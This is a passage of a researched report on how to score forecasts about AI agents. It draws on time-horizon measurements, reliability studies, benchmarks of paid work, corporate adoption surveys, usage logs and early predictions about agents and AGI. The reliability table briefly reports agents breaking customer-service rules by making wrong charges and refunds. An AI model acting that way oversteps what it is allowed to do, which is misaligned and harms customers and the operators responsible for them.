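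The growth rate on software tasks has held up well, though any single horizon could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The method is less well supported outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work in which the time a task takes humans poorly predicted whether AI would succeed, both in understanding video and across a broad range of paid work. METR expects horizons in different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

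### How much shorter tasks must be for agents to be reliable

An agent with a 12-hour horizon fails at half of all 12-hour tasks, which few employers would tolerate. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to estimate how much shorter the tasks must be for a better success rate. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at every moment of a task, much as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay at every moment. This is the continuous version of the formula *p*ⁿ for a task of *n* steps. The probability of success then halves each time the task gets longer by *h*:

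*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Turning this round, the longest task that an agent completes with probability *p* is *t* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*).

| Required success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 3 h 52 min |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1 h 49 min |
| 99% | 1/69 | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 1 minute |

Under this model, the doubling time determines how long agents take to reach higher reliability on tasks of a given length. If the 50% horizon doubles every four months, the 99% horizon reaches today's 50% horizon after about six doublings, or two years.

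Measured 80% horizons are shorter than the half-life model predicts. Under the model, the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times as long. The gap was far wider for Opus 4.6, for which METR first reported 14.5 hours at 50% and about 1 hour at 80%. With the corrected 50% figure of 12 hours, the half-life model predicts almost 4 hours at 80%. Even if the correction had raised the 80% figure by half, the 50% horizon would be between seven and eight times as long as the 80% horizon.

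The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. Suppose an agent faces two equally common kinds of task, one it handles badly, with a half-life of 1 hour, and one it handles well, with a half-life of 100 hours. Its overall success rate falls to 80% on 44-minute tasks and to 50% on 4.9-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is then about a seventh of the 50% horizon, even though the half-life model holds exactly for each kind of task.

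In METR's tests, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. A model's repeated runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if runs were independent and METR's curve were right. Trying again after a failure will therefore often fail too, but a user who learns which tasks an agent is good at can get much better results than its 80% horizon suggests.

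Chance still plays a large part in whether agents complete the longest tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a member of METR's staff, counts 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and another ten only some of the time.

Some of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may also be an artefact of the fit. Too strong a regularisation penalty can flatten the curve, which pushes the two horizons apart, and the few long tasks only weakly constrain the top of the curve. One comment on *METR time horizons now 10x year* pointed out that the two horizons had historically grown at nearly the same rate. In the original data, they doubled every 207 and 204 days respectively.

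At 99% reliability, the estimated horizon depends more on the choice of curve than on the data. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, METR's logistic formula puts the 99% horizon at about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, while the half-life model puts it at 1/69. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the estimates are about three and a half minutes and ten minutes. The two curves are hard to tell apart near the middle of the range. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both to results on mathematical programming puzzles, and they agreed closely on which models were better and roughly on the horizons. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a handful of faulty ones could ruin the estimate. Nobody can yet use these data to predict when agents will be 99% reliable on hour-long tasks.

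### Running the same task again

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied reliability separately from capability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, using two tests. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service tasks, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. The team kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

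Rabanser and colleagues had an agent attempt each task five times, with the model's deliberate randomness switched off where possible. They then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and field names. They also asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

| Dimension | What they measured | Result |
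|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, similar steps and a similar cost | Low for every model; agents chose similar actions but in varying order |
| Robustness | Whether success survived tool failures, format changes and rewording | Close to the maximum for failures and formats; uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matched actual success | Better calibrated in recent models; on GAIA, no better at telling successes from failures |
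| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how badly | Far fewer violations by the newest models; wrong charges and refunds were the most common |

Their overall score, which averages the first three dimensions, improved only slightly over 24 months of new models. There were moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The paper first appeared in February 2026. The later conference version corrected an error in the consistency measure and covered models up to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The gains were still small.

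Comparing two success rates shows how consistent an agent is. Pass@*k* is the chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* tries, and pass^*k* is the chance that it succeeds every time. If an agent has an independent 80% chance of success on every run, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, while its pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If it always solves four tasks in five and never solves the fifth, both rates are 80%. An ordinary accuracy score is 80% in both cases, so it doesn't show the difference. Rabanser and colleagues found a clear gap between the two rates, so agents that were able to solve a task often did not solve it on every try.

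The relevant rate depends on the use. If software can check the answers, an agent can try five times and keep an answer that passes. An agent that issues refunds for an airline gets one try per customer.

The finding of slow progress depends on how Rabanser and colleagues defined consistency. For a task with success rate *p*, their measure of consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², which equals 1 if an agent always succeeds and also if it always fails. If an agent improves from no successes in five attempts to four, its score falls from 1 to 0.36, even though any customer would prefer the improved agent. They chose this measure to keep reliability separate from accuracy. The measure helps explain why smaller models, which fail more consistently, often scored at least as high on consistency as larger ones.

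Rabanser and colleagues' result is consistent with METR's 80% horizon, which grew about as fast as the 50% horizon up to 2025. Agents succeeded four times in five on increasingly long tasks, but there were still tasks on which they were erratic, and those got longer too. A forecast that "agents will be reliable by 2026" could therefore be correct by METR's measure and wrong by Rabanser and colleagues'. For a forecast about unattended work, pass^*k* on the relevant tasks is the fairest test, because it counts only repeated success.

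The study has limits. Its two tests cover a small part of what agents do, and 26 airline tasks is a very small sample. Each test used only one scaffold, and another might have given steadier results. A language model judged whether agents had broken the rules.

### Tests closer to paid work

Automatic scoring lets METR run thousands of trials, but it favours tidy tasks. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months* notes that maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's automated tests, usually for poor quality or for ignoring the project's conventions. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, so messiness seems to delay progress more than stop it.

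OSWorld tests agents on simple computer jobs, which are a little closer to office work. The best score had reached 72.6% by the end of 2025. For a later version of the test, OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The two 72.6% scores come from different tests, so they don't show that agents made no progress in 2026. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

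Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It measures how often an agent's work on freelance projects that clients had paid for is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

That is a sixteenfold increase in 13 months, which few people would have predicted from the first result. Clients would still have been worse off with the best agent on nearly three projects in five. Models also differed widely. GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about a working week, yet it matched the professional on only one project in five, while another model released the same autumn did so twice as often. A forecast about how well "AI agents" do paid work could therefore be right about the best model and badly wrong about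 the others on the market.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, the research group that assessed the 2025 forecasting survey. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the employee standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

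Hong describes mostly weaknesses that an automatic scorer would miss. Models settled for their first attempt, reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious defect in an agent that must decide when a job is finished. The sample is one organisation's work, and the standard that none met was a hard one. An average of 82% suggests that much of the work was usable after editing.

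METR included a few tasks of this kind in its November 2026 set. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the reliability study, said the result didn't surprise him. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) sees a similar shortfall in OpenAI's and Google's data on their employees' tasks.

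Training is one reason for the gap. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. Computers can do this for code and mathematics, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was the right choice.

Even so, agents have improved at the design task. A year earlier METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar", and Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". METR has too few such tasks to estimate a rate of progress and cannot convert the ratings into human working time, so forecasters do not yet have a trend in agents' judgement to extrapolate.

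## Measuring how widely agents are used and with what effect

Many forecasts are about how many people will use agents, which is harder to establish than what agents can do because no single source counts every user. A grader can draw on surveys of executives, official statistics, the usage logs of companies that sell agents, and those companies' revenue. These sources disagree. In 2026, surveys put the share of organisations using agents at between 22% and 88%, so a forecast about "half of all companies" could be scored as right or wrong depending on which survey the grader chose.

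### What executives report

McKinsey, a consultancy that has surveyed companies about AI for nearly a decade, asked 1,719 people in May and June 2026 how far their organisations had got with agents (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). It defined agents as AI systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. Among organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% were "scaling" agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share was flat at 22%.

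Scaling is the stage after experimenting and piloting, and an organisation counts as scaling if it has reached that stage in at least one business function. No single function came close to 40%. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of all respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Adding up the shares for all eleven functions suggests that the average organisation in the scaling group was scaling agents in about three of them.

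McKinsey asked separately about software coding agents. About two in ten respondents said their organisations were scaling them, rising to 31% at larger organisations. Nearly a third said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. Anthropic, which sells coding agents, makes a much stronger claim in a heading of *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, that nearly all organisations are adopting them. Both findings could be true, because McKinsey's question about scaling is more demanding, and a company can adopt a tool by letting a few programmers try it.

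### Why the answers differ so much

KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, gets higher figures than McKinsey. It put the deployment of agents at 62% in the third quarter of 2026. According to Human Resources Director's *Companies are scaling AI. Do employees know how to use it?* (2026), the respondents were 314 senior leaders of US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. In KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026), a survey across 20 countries, 32% of respondents were deploying and scaling agents and a further 27% were orchestrating several. The highest figure comes from KPMG's global technology report, in which 88% of the companies surveyed had built agentic AI into their systems, according to the Chinese newspaper 证券时报's *报告：88%的受访企业表示已将代理式AI融入系统之中* (2026).

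Somebody grading a forecast in autumn 2026 could therefore have chosen from at least these figures:

| Source | Respondents | What counts as using agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 证券时报, on KPMG's technology report | 2,500 technology executives, 27 countries | Agentic AI built into the company's systems | 88% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 595 people at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | At least experimenting | 73% |
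| KPMG, US survey | 314 leaders, companies with revenue of $1 billion or more | "Deployment" | 62% |
| KPMG, global survey | Companies in 20 countries | Scaling agents or orchestrating several | 59% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | The same 595 people | Scaling in at least one function | 40% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,035 people at smaller organisations | Scaling in at least one function | 22% |

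The figures differ mostly because surveys start counting companies at different stages of adoption. McKinsey's figure for large organisations rises from 40% to 73% when companies that are only experimenting or running pilots are included. The 53% in KPMG's US *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) consists of 29% scaling agents across several functions, 18% orchestrating several agents and 6% developing or implementing multi-agent systems. Including the 35% that were running pilots would have raised the total to 88%. Company size matters less, but accounts for a difference of 18 points in McKinsey's survey.

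KPMG's second-quarter survey and McKinsey's took place in almost the same weeks and used the same revenue threshold, but KPMG's figure was 53% and McKinsey's was 40%. Leaving out KPMG's 6% who were developing or implementing multi-agent systems cuts the gap to seven points. KPMG surveyed only 204 people, so chance could produce a gap of that size even if both surveys had sampled at random from the same companies. KPMG also asked only senior leaders in the United States, while McKinsey asked people at all levels around the world.

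KPMG's summary of the third quarter describes the 62% inconsistently, as "deployment" in one place and "building, testing, or deploying" in another. If "testing" included pilots, the comparable figure for the second quarter would be 88%, and the use of agents would have fallen sharply. KPMG instead reports a rise from 53%, so the 62% probably excludes pilots.

Respondents can also change their minds about what an agent is. In KPMG's US series, deployment rose from 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 33% in the second, according to CIO Dive. It reached 42% in the third quarter and fell to 26% in the fourth. KPMG (2026) reported 54% for the next quarter. It seems unlikely that more than a third of the companies with agents switched them off in the autumn and that even more companies switched them on in the winter. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation too, since the standard error of the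 difference between two random samples of 130 people would be about six points, and the drop was 16.

Steve Chase, KPMG's head of AI, offers another explanation in the firm's *AI at Scale* (2026): leaders had adopted more sophisticated definitions of a true agent. Whatever the cause, a forecast that 40% of large US companies would deploy agents by the end of 2025 would have looked correct against the third-quarter results but wrong against the fourth-quarter ones.

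### Official statistics and surveys of employees

Official surveys usually have much better samples, but their questions tend to be about AI in general. In December 2026 Fortune reported US Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do over 60% of computing and publishing firms. A business that uses agents also uses AI, so if respondents understood the question, no more than about a quarter of US businesses can have been using agents.

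The Census figure is compatible with 62% of large companies deploying agents, because it counts every company equally, regardless of size. If an economy had one company of 1,000 employees and 99 companies of ten, and only the large company used agents, then 1% of companies would use them, but that company would employ about half of all workers. Forecasts that "most businesses" will use agents are therefore far harder to meet than similar forecasts about large businesses, or about the businesses where most people work.

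A Gallup survey found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and that 16% used it daily. The share counted as users therefore depends heavily on how often someone must use AI to qualify. These figures include chatbots as well as agents.

Employees and executives may also have different impressions of the same company. *Human Resources Director* compares KPMG's finding that 44% of organisations report significant adoption by their workforce with a May 2026 Gallup result, in which only 25% of US employees said their employer had communicated a clear plan for AI. Part of the difference comes from the companies themselves, because those KPMG surveyed are much larger than average.

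### What usage logs add

Logs record what people did, so they don't depend on what people call an agent. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied logs from Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, doubling about every two months. That was faster than METR's time horizon was growing, but from a low base. Of the people with personal accounts who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% had used Codex.

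| Accounts | Share of users who used Codex in 28 days | Codex's share of all text produced |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Business and other organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

The two columns differ because people who use Codex use it heavily. The average engineer with an organisational account got 26.8% of their AI output from Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of the output for all these engineers combined. A forecast that most AI use at work would go through agents by mid-2026 was therefore correct for OpenAI's business customers if use is measured by total text produced, but not if it is measured by averaging each person's share.

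Users also gave Codex larger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of users with personal accounts made at least one request that month for work that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%. A language model estimated these times from a small sample of accounts. The figures cover what users requested, not whether Codex completed it.

Even with logs, researchers must decide what counts as an agent. Johnston and colleagues treat Codex as the agent and ChatGPT as the chatbot, but about 40% of exchanges with Codex used no outside tool, and 22% of exchanges with ChatGPT used one. OpenAI employed or paid all six authors, and only OpenAI can check the underlying records.

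In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%.

Anthropic contrasts agent runs of about 42 minutes with METR's estimate at the time that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours. This comparison exaggerates the gap between what agents can do and what people let them do, because METR measures how long tasks take humans, and an agent may do several hours of human work in 42 minutes.

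Each provider's logs also reflect its own customers. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls through Anthropic's public interface for developers. The Decoder reported this under the headline *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which goes too far, since more than half of the calls came from elsewhere. The existing log studies have a larger gap, according to the review *How are AI agents used?* (2026). They mostly cover US platforms, so they give little idea of how people use Chinese agents.

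Judging the quality of the work from logs is harder still. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. When users had at least an intermediate grasp of the subject, a language model that read the transcripts judged 91% to 92% of sessions at least partly successful. Only 28% to 33% were full successes with hard evidence, such as passing tests. Anthropic could not observe whether anyone later used the code. The study also leaves out agents that run without a person in the conversation. These make up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity and most resemble the autonomous agents in many forecasts.

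### Agents that shop, book and browse

Consumer agents are less well documented. The largest early study, *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025), used logs from July to October 2025 from Comet, the AI search company Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. Of the requests to the agent, 55% were for personal purposes, 30% for work and 16% for education. Productivity tasks such as editing documents and managing email accounted for 36%, learning and research for 21%, media for 16% and shopping for 10%.

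Even the 10% shopping share overstates how often the agent bought anything, because it includes requests where the agent only looked for products. Of all requests, 6% involved searching for and filtering products. The most common task was help with course exercises, at 9%. Over time, users' requests shifted from travel and media towards productivity, learning and careers, which is some evidence against forecasts that booking trips would make agents popular.

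Comet's first users were also unusual. People who got the browser on its first day made, on average, nine times as many requests to the agent as people who joined when it opened to everybody in October. This was partly because they had used the browser for about five times as long, but they were also twice as likely to use the agent at all. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first few weeks would have greatly overestimated how much the general public would use the agent.

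In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people try typical advertised tasks on two consumer agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Participants were generally impressed but had serious difficulties. The agents' abilities did not match what people expected, and the agents were poor at monitoring their own work, which made them hard to collaborate with. The sample is too small to estimate how common these problems are, and both products date from 2025, but the findings suggest why a successful demonstration may not lead to regular use.

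### Revenue from coding agents

Revenue is harder to inflate than a survey answer, because customers have to pay. Anthropic announced that Claude Code's annualised revenue reached $1 billion in November 2025, six months after its general release, and exceeded $2.5 billion by February 2026. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so the $1 billion figure represents about $83 million a month. A forecast that coding agents would "earn $1 billion in 2025" could be graded right or wrong depending on whether the grader used the annualised rate or the revenue received during the year.

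These figures are good evidence that programmers wanted agents. They are weaker evidence of how many people did, since a few heavy users can generate much of the revenue, and prices change. If the price of a token, the unit of text by which developers usually charge for AI, falls by half and customers use three times as many, revenue rises by only 50% while usage triples. Tinkoff and colleagues report that consumption has grown faster than prices have fallen. An AI laboratory's total revenue, a popular subject for forecasting questions, is a worse measure of agent use because it includes revenue from chatbots.

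Providers' revenue from agents is what their customers spend, and that spending can grow for some time without any gain in productivity. About one in five of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Rahsaan Shears of KPMG told *Human Resources Director* that a careless company could easily create an agent that costs more than paying somebody to do the work.

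### Whether agents make programmers faster

The best-known experiment on this question is METR's trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

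The result applied to AI tools from early 2025 and to people who knew their projects extremely well. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on over 800 tasks. The estimates that METR (2026) published in February pointed the other way:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
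| Those who returned, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New recruits, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero effect, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to how much AI helps. By late 2025 many developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others.

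An experiment can miss a large time saving if developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one 20-hour task that AI reduces to two hours. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the long task out of the experiment for fear of having to do it by hand, the measured saving is zero. One participant described avoiding tasks of this kind.

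METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's explanation, although both analyses lack the tasks that developers never submitted. Some developers also started an agent and turned to something else while it ran, so they could not easily say how long the first task had taken.

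Time saved on a task is also different from value. An agent might help a programmer build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week. If nobody would have paid for a week's work on it, the gain is worth much less than a week of the programmer's time. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of the work to the respondent's team or leadership. The median answer among 349 technical workers was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR adds that there are reasons to doubt a figure so large. The trial in early 2025 is one of them.

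### Profits and jobs

The benefits that individuals report have been slow to appear in company profits. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 80% of respondents who used AI in their jobs said it had improved their productivity, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit. That share was about the same in 2025, even though far more large organisations were scaling agents in 2026.

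The question covers all AI. A company that gained 0.1% in 2025 and 3% in 2026 would have answered yes both times, so a flat share does not rule out a growing effect. But the share of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its value significant was also flat, at about 6%. If agents had transformed profits at many companies by mid-2026, that figure should have risen. KPMG's finding that 58% of organisations report measurable business value is a weaker claim, because faster decisions and a better customer experience count as value.

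Johnston and colleagues cite the electrification of factories as a reason to expect a delay. At first, many owners only replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor. The larger gains came when they gave machines their own small motors and rearranged the building, a change that took decades to spread. The delay may be shorter for agents, because companies can reorganise their use of software much more cheaply than they can rebuild a factory. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the respondents who reported the largest gains said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. However, successful companies may find it easier to reorganise.

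In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. A change of respondents does not explain the difference, because the samples were similar and the 552 people who answered in both years showed the same pattern. The share expecting a reduction over the following year rose to 39% in 2026, but it is too early to score that forecast.

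### Choosing a measure for a forecast

For scoring a forecast about the share of companies using agents, repeated rounds of one survey are safer than figures from several surveys, as long as the question stays the same. The grader should decide which stage of use and company size to count before looking at the results. For large organisations, McKinsey's survey is better than KPMG's because it defines an agent in the question and has more respondents. Neither is suitable for a forecast about all businesses, which needs an official survey that asks specifically about agents.

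Logs are best for scoring forecasts about how many people use a named product and how much they delegate to it, but they cannot show what share of the public uses agents of any kind. Revenue is the right measure for forecasts of sales and a useful check on claims of rapid adoption.

Claims that agents save time need experimental evidence, because the developers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed so badly. Trials like METR's are becoming harder to run as fewer people agree to work without AI. METR is considering shorter trials, higher pay, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. When scoring forecasts about jobs, a grader should prefer payroll records to managers' expectations and require evidence that agents caused the change.

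Some forecasters predicted only that "most large companies will be using agents" by a certain date, so whether they were right depends on what counts as use. In McKinsey's data, 70% of large organisations were at least trying agents in mid-2025, so the forecast was already true then if experiments count. It was still false a year later if companies must be scaling agents.

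## Scoring predictions made before 2020

In the mid-1990s many computer scientists expected software agents to sort people's mail, arrange their meetings and shop for them within a few years. Others had been predicting for decades when a machine would match human intelligence as a whole. In 2016 several hundred researchers predicted when machines would be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry. Many of the predicted dates have passed.

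### Software agents in the 1990s

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known research programme on agents. In 1994 she complained that people had to start every computer task themselves and monitor everything the computer did, according to Elon University's collection of early predictions. MIT News reported in 1995 that she expected users to delegate many of these tasks to various agents.

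Her group built prototypes that Nwana (1996) described in *Software Agents*, a survey of the field. One agent scheduled meetings and learned, for instance, that its user disliked Friday afternoons. Another picked out news articles after its user had shown it good and bad examples. Kasbah was a planned marketplace in which agents would find, negotiate for and buy goods for their owners.

Maes's main claim, that the usual way of operating a computer "will have to change", had no deadline, so it cannot be scored. According to Elon University's records, she told *Wired* in 1995 that she expected her mail agent to become a product within about two years. That was premature, since filters that learned to recognise junk mail became common only in the early 2000s, and they did a small part of what she had in mind. Her company had more success with Firefly, which recommended music by finding people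 with similar tastes. Recommendation software later became a huge business, but it hardly counts as an agent because it leaves the user to act on its suggestions.

The boldest forecast came from Ovum, a British market research company, which expected sales of agent software and products in the United States and Europe to reach at least $3.9 billion by 2000, up from an estimated $476 million in 1995. That required growth of 52% a year. Nwana, who worked at BT's research laboratories, thought the forecast was too optimistic.

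Ovum's forecast of agent sales cannot be scored as written, because the total depends on what counts as an agent. Vendors were already selling disk compressors as "compression agents". On a strict definition, the forecast was far too early, since even Claude Code did not reach sales on that scale until 2026. General Magic, which made the leading software for agents that would travel between computers to do jobs such as reserving flights, closed in 2002.

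Christine Guilfoyle, an analyst whose figures Nwana used, predicted in 1995 that within ten years most new IT development would be "affected" by agents and many consumer products would contain them. Almost any outcome would count as "affected". The claim about consumer products was premature, although by 2005 people could buy a robot vacuum cleaner that reacted to its surroundings.

Nwana's own forecasts did better:

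- In the short term, simple agents for filtering mail and scheduling would go on sale, and vendors would describe ordinary software as agents. Both predictions were met.
- In three to five years, agents would do some restricted buying and selling. By 2000 eBay would raise a user's bid automatically up to a chosen limit, so this was met on a generous reading. It was premature if the agent has to decide what to buy.
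- After more than seven years, agents would be able to collaborate, learn and act autonomously. This sets an earliest date and no latest one, and nothing of the kind arrived before 2003.

Nwana also recorded doubts about whether people wanted agents. Bob Balaban, who designed systems at Lotus, said he knew exactly what he wanted and did not need software to guess. The developers of another scheduling agent had collected five user-years of experience with it but had not shown that it reduced anyone's workload.

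### Dates for artificial general intelligence

People who predicted AGI usually pictured something that acts. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) used the *Star Wars* robots C-3PO and R2-D2 as examples. In 2007, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

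Three surveys add to the dates that individuals gave. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports answers collected in 2012 and 2013 from 170 of the 549 people approached, including participants in AGI conferences and highly cited AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) covers 352 machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016.

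| Forecast | Event | Date | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1960, repeated in 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 or 1985 | Premature |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | The technological means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Premature |
| Ben Goertzel, 2006 | A "positive Singularity", if people really try | 2016 | Unscorable |
| Shane Legg, 2011 | Human-level AGI | 50% by 2028 | Open |
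| Baum and colleagues | AI passes a third-grade exam | 50% by 2030 | Overtaken |
| Baum and colleagues | AI passes a Turing test | 50% by 2040 | Overtaken if a five-minute test counts |
| Baum and colleagues | AI does research worthy of a Nobel Prize | 50% by 2045 | Overtaken if mathematics counts |
| Müller and Bostrom | AI can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 50% by 2040 | Open |
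| Grace and colleagues | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2061 | Open |

The verdict on Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, is open to dispute. If somebody builds a superhuman system on computers that already existed in 2023, the means arguably existed by then. He also wrote that he would be surprised if such a system came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not ended.

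Goertzel gave his ten-year date in a talk about what a determined effort could achieve. Nobody made an effort on that scale, so the forecast was never tested. His colleagues apparently doubted that money was the main obstacle. When they considered a scenario with $100 billion of extra funding in the 2009 survey (or $1 billion on some forms, because of a typo), their dates moved by only a few years, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*.

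Participants in that survey were too cautious about all three events in the table, at least on generous readings. By March 2023 GPT-4 was doing well in university entrance exams, which are much harder than a test for nine-year-olds. In an experiment published in 2025, people who chatted for five minutes with GPT-4.5 and a human picked the AI as the human 73% of the time. A longer test with expert judges would be harder to pass. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and a committee of outside experts accepted the proof in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, so a strict grader would wait for a comparable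 discovery in physics or medicine. The events happened in the same order as their median predicted dates, although individual participants had disagreed about the order.

Müller and Bostrom's question is harder to satisfy because many of the professions it covers involve physical work. They later wished they had said whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. Their respondents' median date for a 10% chance was 2022. The equivalent date was 2020 for the Turing test in the 2009 survey and 2025 for machines that outperform people at everything in the 2016 survey. All three dates passed without the event, as one would usually expect from a 10% forecast.

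The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than anything the respondents know. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which should happen no later than machines doing the same for every task. The answer was 2138, 77 years later than the date given for every task. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports a follow-up survey in late 2019 in which the 50% date for human-level AI was 2060, so three years of progress had hardly changed the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that by 2023 a similar survey gave 2047.

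Forecasts also depended on who was surveyed. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, four in five of those who voted thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. In 2009, half of the AGI enthusiasts surveyed by Baum and colleagues expected AI to pass a Turing test by 2040.

### Why so many dates are about 20 years away

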